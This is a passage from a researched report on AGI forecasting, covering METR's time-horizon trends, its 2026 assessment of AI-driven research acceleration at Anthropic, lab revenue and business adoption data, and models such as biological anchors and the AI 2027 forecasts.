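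The trend could flatten if its inputs stop growing as fast. Kwa and colleagues name compute growth as the factor most likely to slow the trend, and the one-time boost from scaling up reinforcement learning may already be over.

Measurements so far cannot settle the question, because the curves separate only at task lengths METR has been unable to measure. In the next table, the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. The 10% changes in the table are hypothetical.

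| Later doublings | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months |
| All take four months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Each takes 10% more time than the last | 15 months | 38 months |

The three curves reach month-long tasks within about three months of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in the starting value, but they reach year-long tasks 17 months apart. If the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

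### What horizon would amount to AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because of an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He reasoned that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people who had a month for each task would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long new employees need to become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as they do.

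Ngo's standard covers every kind of task, whereas METR's one-month horizon refers to software and research tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues draw this distinction, though they suspect that a system with a one-month horizon on their tasks would be capable in other fields too. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers had missed the distinction and taken the study as a forecast of AGI within five years. A one-month horizon would be better evidence for a milestone such as the Automated Coder than for AI that can do most jobs, though even the Automated Coder has to handle the messy parts of programming.

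METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even a hundredfold gap may not delay AGI by much, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. METR's follow-up work supports this reply to the critics, since it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the tests in those fields may also have been unusually tidy.

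The reply fails if reliability on real work grows more slowly than test scores. For the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success to grow from 16 minutes to a working month, it must double 9.3 times. That would take about three years at one doubling every four months, but nearly fifteen years at one every 19 months or so, the rate implied by the rough fit to OpenAI's figures.

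## Evidence from inside the laboratories that AI speeds up AI research

If AI already helps to build better AI, benchmark scores and task lengths could rise faster even if chips and spending grow no faster than before. Outsiders can hardly measure this effect, because the research takes place inside a few companies whose staff use new models before anyone else. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data.

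### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and what might limit it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

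*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers where a redaction mattered. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

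KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, so they are less likely to have read one into the data.

### How much faster the models are improving

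The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

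Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Without them, the data would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after.

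Toby Ord still prefers something close to that explanation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's point that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. After a one-off jump, later models' scores should rise in parallel with the old trend from a higher level, whereas after a lasting change they should move further and further above it. METR thought the newest models made a lasting change more plausible, but three models finished within about four months provide little data for telling the two apart.

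The confidence interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez writes that almost every variation METR tried still gave a speed-up of around two. Two is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the benchmark data alone do not rule out a much smaller speed-up.

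The speed-up estimate of 1.9 would also be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which METR warns may be the case. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured (a hypothetical figure), the speed-up would be about 1.6. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller relative to its rivals than relative to its own past, which gives this concern some support. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests.

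The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a roughly steady pace since the spring of 2024, so the public record shows no doubling in the pace of progress across the industry. That record excludes models used only inside companies, so it could miss a recent acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's finding about Anthropic. He expected to cast doubt on the finding but ended up convinced by it.

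All of these comparisons use "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Nobody has shown that progress on messier work has accelerated as much. The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, although models have recently produced results on problems that had been open for decades.

From all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR based this conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, rather than on the unredacted benchmark scores. The unredacted evidence alone still gives good grounds to believe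 that progress sped up, but much weaker grounds to believe that its pace doubled.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but doubts that they can explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

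The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. One published argument for it is that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had changed which experiments they run. One said that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

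The 80% applies to the increase in the rate of progress, not to the whole rate. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of it. AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.72, so the AI-attributable acceleration is about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Overall acceleration | AI-attributable acceleration |
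|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's judgement | 1.3 | 1.24 |
| Ord's reading of the benchmark scores | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| METR's central judgement | 2 | 1.8 |
| High end of METR's judgement | 3 | 2.6 |

Keeping AI's share at 80% in every row is a simplification. If hiring and other causes added a fixed amount, AI's share would be smaller in the top two rows. But Anthropic's staff already used AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the figures would be higher if compared with research done without any AI. If AI had made progress 10% faster in that earlier period (another invented figure), 1.72 would become about 1.9.

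METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that a lack of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis too, so outsiders cannot check how close any of these limits is.

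### What a twelvefold gain in productivity means

In October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated them as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

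People can easily misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. The models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial does not show how useful today's much stronger agents are. The programmers' error explains only a small part of the gap at Anthropic. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would reduce a reported 12 to about 8.

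Most of the gap probably comes from work that AI does not speed up. Suppose that half of a research project's time originally went on tasks that staff now do 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs and deciding what the results mean. The first half now takes about 4% of the original total and the second still takes 50%, so the project takes 54% as long as before and the research is 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but the example shows that a true twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with METR's estimate for the company.

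Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had previously, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, nevertheless says he thinks the figure may imply that Anthropic's researchers work more than twice as fast. Kwa describes this as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

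People disagree about how useful the additional code is. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the output of both, because the other work would then fill the whole day. An eightfold rise in code therefore means researchers now write code they would not have bothered to write before. Kwa's argument depends on this code contributing to research. One reader objected that a team that codes faster can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

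METR had discounted staff surveys earlier in the year, when they suggested that AI was having less effect. In May, reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

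### Anthropic's risk report and its replies

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company had become less confident of this because models were close to the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a review published alongside its own assessment, METR said that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. "Less than two" was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic's estimate was to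 two.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. When AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, Anthropic is supposed to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything in its AI development. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. By the calculation above, AI's contribution is about 1.7 or 1.8, so whether Anthropic has crossed it may depend on counting the total acceleration or only the part due to AI.

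According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its latest IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications. The admission is somewhat credible because it creates obligations for the company, although a company about to sell shares may also benefit from a reputation for fast progress.

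Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

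The second reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot judge whether it justifies removing so much. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, which is about 100 pages long. This would allow some independent scrutiny without revealing the details to competitors.

### Measures of automated research

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its research work into six levels by how much of it AI carries out, from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any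 area Anthropic measured.

The overall speed-up depends on both the share of work AI takes over and how much faster people do the rest. If AI took over 26% of the work without using any human time, and the rest went no faster, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To reach 1.7 times, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.26 times as fast with AI's help. This assumes that the percentages are shares of working time and that no work has to wait for computing power. The index is therefore consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

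The measure relies on Anthropic's own models to rate the work, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge what AI has produced. Other companies have no standard method for publishing comparable figures. Moderate errors would not erase a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but if the models consistently overrate AI's role, they could exaggerate both the level and the growth.

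OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This is a far lower bar than the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also choose the research directions.

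OpenAI's claim is true only if an intern can often fail and often need help. According to OpenAI's own figures, its agents in October still failed at most research tasks of even four to eight hours. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the successes at that length needed human intervention.

OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model is rated High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.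 The definition of High doesn't specify a rate of progress, so the rating isn't enough to confirm that OpenAI has sped up as much as Anthropic.

### Evidence that research is still hard to automate

Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's own research tasks. The length of these tasks that agents can complete with 80% reliability has stayed nearly flat, but one would expect it to grow if agents were taking over research.

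But agents can save time at much lower reliability if someone checks their work. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, briefing the agent and checking its result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task personally whenever the agent fails. At the 13% success rate that OpenAI reported in March for tasks of four to eight hours, the average time is 5.7 hours, a saving of 5%. At October's 35%, it is 4.4 hours, a saving of 27%. The half-hour is an assumption made for illustration, and many research results take far longer to check, which would reduce or eliminate the saving. Still, Naam's flat horizons are better evidence against unsupervised research than against a speed-up of the kind METR describes.

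Kirgis and colleagues also tested agents working alone in two case studies, and found that the agents managed the engineering but not the research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the internal models METR assessed. However, Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness in public models on tasks that call for judgement.

These failures limit how far the present kind of speed-up can go. Suppose, for illustration, that choosing questions and interpreting results takes a quarter of all research time. If AI made everything else instantaneous but didn't help with that quarter, research could become at most four times as fast. To go beyond that limit, AI would have to get better at the judgement it lacked in these tests.

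## Revenue, adoption and productivity

Forecasters use revenue to check whether the abilities that benchmarks measure are worth money, because laboratories can choose which test results to publish but not what customers will pay. A firm that keeps buying AI after trying it has probably found a use for it. If scores rise while most firms hardly use the models, the tests may overstate how useful the models are. Both inferences are uncertain, because investors' money can keep prices below cost and firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

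### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Both companies quote a run rate, or annualised revenue, which estimates a year's revenue if recent sales continued. In the simplest version, a company that sold $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

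| Date | Company | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion | Press report |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | about $71 billion | Company's stock-market filing |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Company's stock-market filing |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | close to $50 billion | Chief financial officer |
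| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The two September figures for OpenAI conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave the higher one a day before the quarter ended, and Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, gave the lower one in a November interview. Mills's sources may have used a different measure, but Friar's figure is more trustworthy because she spoke on the record.

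Companies that offer shares to the American public must have their annual accounts audited, but interim accounts and run rates don't require an audit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company's filing lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that an amended filing adds revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total for the first nine months to $33.2 billion.

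These accounts support Anthropic's run rate. Four times the third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, slightly below the $71 billion reported for the end of the quarter, as expected when sales are rising. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four times that is $40 billion, well short of $50 billion. A surge in sales after the launch of GPT-6 in September could explain the larger gap. The two companies calculate revenue differently, so comparisons between them are only approximate.

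Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in those nine months. About $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge, which arose because the company's convertible notes and similar instruments became more valuable, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The operating loss was about $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue, so revenue nearly covered the company's running costs. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter alone, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. OpenAI's revenue is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's that people would pay what the technology costs.

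Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year, and its run rate grew slightly faster than that in October. OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The people who disclosed this blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only on 17 November, so the model can't explain the lack of growth in October. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October, which suggests that customers were still spending more on AI overall.

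Anthropic's existing customers provide the best evidence of usefulness, because they had tried the product and then bought far more of it. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that these customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* attributes the growth particularly to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and names Meta among its largest customers. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that trained models on Claude's answers. So part of the demand comes from the AI industry itself, and the revenue is better evidence of usefulness for programming than for other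 work.

The two run rates add up to $131 billion, about 0.1% of world output. Even from this small base, revenue can't keep growing at the recent pace for long. If Anthropic's $81 billion grew tenfold a year, which is slower than its growth in 2025, it would reach $81 trillion after three years, more than two thirds of current world output. Extending the revenue curve that far means assuming that AI will transform the economy.

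### How many firms use AI

The United States Census Bureau has the best regular data on AI adoption. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in the previous two weeks.

Until November 2025, the question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services. On that wording, the share rose from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% by September 2025, depending on the size of the firm. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable. The share of all American businesses using AI, on the wider definition, rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's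 *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41%. At this pace, half of all businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029.

Other surveys find much higher shares. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a share of 86% among 2,473 small businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, but that group isn't representative of small businesses in general. The Census Bureau also counts only AI use in the past two weeks, and many of the businesses it surveys have just a few employees.

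A firm counts as an AI user whether one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot or agents write most of its software. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% of those using it had not changed the size of their workforce.

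Counting firms also misses most of the recent growth. The share of American businesses using AI rose about 1.4-fold in eleven months, whereas Anthropic's twelve-month revenue rose about 13-fold in the year to September. Firms new to AI probably account for little of that increase. Most of it must come from heavier use and from customers who previously bought from a competitor. The number of users can therefore grow slowly while use grows very fast, so long as a minority of firms does most of the buying.

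### What happens to programmers' output

Programming is AI's best-selling use and the one researchers have studied most closely. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. This time, programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

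METR distrusted these results because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks from the study to avoid doing them without AI. If AI halved the time needed for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% of the total time. But if programmers held back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would show a saving of only 17%. Measuring the effect this way gets harder as the tools become more useful, so METR decided to redesign the study.

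Even a reliable trial of this kind would measure only how fast people finish a given task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find out whether it works. The download result is harder to interpret, since people don't necessarily install more programs because more exist, and companies write much of their software for internal use. Still, the study is a good reason not to measure useful products by the amount of code written. That applies to the claim in Anthropic's filing that its average engineer now contributes 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

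Few tests outside programming use real paid work. On one that does, the Remote Labor Index, AI failed most of the freelance projects even in the best published result. Wiblin says some of the best attempts to measure how models handle messy work are simulated vending machines and a group of agents that organises live events. Such experiments can reveal weaknesses, but they are too few and too unusual to show what share of jobs AI could do.

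### The argument that diffusion takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the gap between impressive models and modest economic effects is unsurprising. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies develop products from it, people and firms start using the products, and the economy reorganises around them. Better models speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on habits, laws, training and organisational structure, which change slowly.

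Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after factories redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

They also claim that some of the knowledge needed for a job can be gained only by doing it. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put vehicles on real roads, learn from their failures and extend the service gradually. If much other work is like this, laboratories can't train a model to do it until employers have let earlier models try, so slow adoption would delay AGI itself.

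The surveys of firms fit the general argument well, but Anthropic's growth fits it less well, because few technologies have gone from $386 million in annual revenue to a run rate of $81 billion in under two years. AI also needs no new wiring, and a better model reaches every customer on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that programmers can adopt AI unusually easily, because they work entirely on computers, can test the results and can undo most mistakes. The main disagreement is over whether lawyers, engineers and hospital managers will adopt it at a similar speed, and revenue earned largely from programming can't settle that.

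### Which AGI dates the economic data affect

Defenders of early dates reply that an AGI forecast concerns what AI can do, not how widely people use it. This is true of most of the milestones forecasters use. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and neither Metaculus question requires anyone to buy or use the system.

Economic data can still show whether some milestones have been reached. HLMI must be both better and cheaper than human workers, so employers would have a strong reason to buy it. If they did not buy it for several years, that would be good evidence that it did not exist. Weak sales would be little evidence against the existence of the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because it may cost five times as much as human labour, and few employers would pay that much.

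Forecasts about AI's effects depend partly on how quickly AI is adopted. This applies to the Institute's experts, who rated how important AI would be by 2040, and to the superforecasters in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, which defined AGI partly by its economic effects. Evidence of slow adoption should move these forecasts later even if models improve as fast as anyone expects.

The Census data on AI adoption have the least bearing on the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a single company can automate its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries. Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September, could reach either milestone while three quarters of American businesses were still not using AI in a typical two-week period. The resulting systems might then improve quickly before the wider economy had changed much. Studies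 of programmers are more relevant to these two milestones than the Census data, though those studies cover only the coding part of research.

But adoption helps fund research on this scale. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or roughly $185 billion a year, while its annual revenue run rate is $50 billion. If its revenue stayed flat, it would have to raise the difference elsewhere or cut spending, and forecast dates that assume rapid growth in compute would move later, even for milestones that don't depend on adoption.

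## Models that turn trends into dates for AGI

To turn a trend in compute, task length or revenue into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to estimate what point on the trend would amount to AGI and how fast the trend will move until then. An error in either estimate can move the date by decades.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built the most influential early model in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. AI systems were still so far from human ability that extrapolating their test scores would have meant little, so Cotra asked instead how much computation brains and evolution had used. Her method has four steps:

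1. Estimate how much training compute such an AI would need with the methods of 2020. One estimate, or "anchor", is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Others assume a brain-like network that learns from tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. The most demanding anchor counts the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history.
2. Weight the anchors by plausibility and combine them into one probability distribution.
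3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms become more efficient.
4. Project how much compute a developer could afford each year, and find when it meets the requirement.

The model's median date was 2050, according to AI Futures Project. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which accounted for AI speeding up AI research, moved the date about ten years earlier.

Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. These figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which uses a review by John Crox to compare the two models' inputs with Epoch AI's data. If AGI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute (an illustrative figure), the slower growth rate would reach that level in about 2042 and the faster one in early 2032. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median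 moved to 2030.

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it triples each year. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

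Critics at the time mostly attacked other parts of the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has replaced deep learning so far, though he was probably right that 2050 was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms almost in passing. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing all but the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result.

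Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that are now typical.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She was now forecasting a more specific and somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and allowed for early AI systems attracting investment and speeding up research. Models had also kept improving with scale, sometimes surprisingly fast. The ten-year shift therefore combined a changed definition, a changed model and new data, and the two medians alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

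### The two models behind *AI 2027*

By 2025, AI systems could do enough for forecasters to extrapolate their abilities directly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published two models that do this alongside *AI 2027*. Both estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive, an AI that can do by itself as much as a company could with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. This is a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder (AC).

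The time-horizon extension model starts from METR's measurements. The modeller chooses a horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder, counts the doublings needed to reach it and estimates how long each will take. The model then shortens that time to allow for AI's help with research. AI Futures Project reports that, with median parameters, the model gave a date for a superhuman coder of January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, and September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant.

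The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems that METR also uses to measure time horizons. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and estimates when AI will reach a very high score. It then adds time for each difference between these problems and real work, such as longer projects, larger codebases and less immediate feedback. Finally, it shortens the total to account for AI's help with research.

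AI Futures Project reports that the two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be confused or missing important factors. Early versions of the models helped move his AGI median earlier, to 2032, while the benchmarks-and-gaps argument helped move Kokotajlo's later by a year.

Critics objected most strongly to the accelerating curve in the time-horizon model, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after a fixed time (40 months if the first doubling takes four), whatever its starting value. An AI that starts with a one-hour horizon reaches year-long tasks (2,000 hours) after 27 months. One that starts at 3.6 seconds, a thousand times shorter, gets there less than nine months later. If every doubling took four months, the shorter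 starting horizon would add 40 months instead. The forecast therefore depends little on what AI can do today, even though that was supposed to be its main evidence.

The group chose this kind of curve because it expects the horizon to become infinite eventually. Even if it does, that doesn't mean it will happen within a few years.

The S-shaped curve in the other model has a different weakness. The modeller has to choose the maximum score, which is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. RE-Bench was also only the starting point, and much of the forecast came from the time added for the gaps, which the forecasters had to estimate largely by judgement.

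AI Futures Project later found mistakes in its own model. The model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would improve twice as fast indefinitely, although discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A programming error also overstated AI's effect on research before it could fully automate coding. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

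### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates an AI company's progress as a feedback loop. More compute and better software raise effective compute, which improves the models' coding ability and research taste. More capable models do more of the research, which improves the software further. The company also needs compute for experiments, so faster coding brings smaller and smaller gains. The parameters vary from one simulation to the next. Some come from data, but AI Futures Project says the rest are "intuitive guesses".

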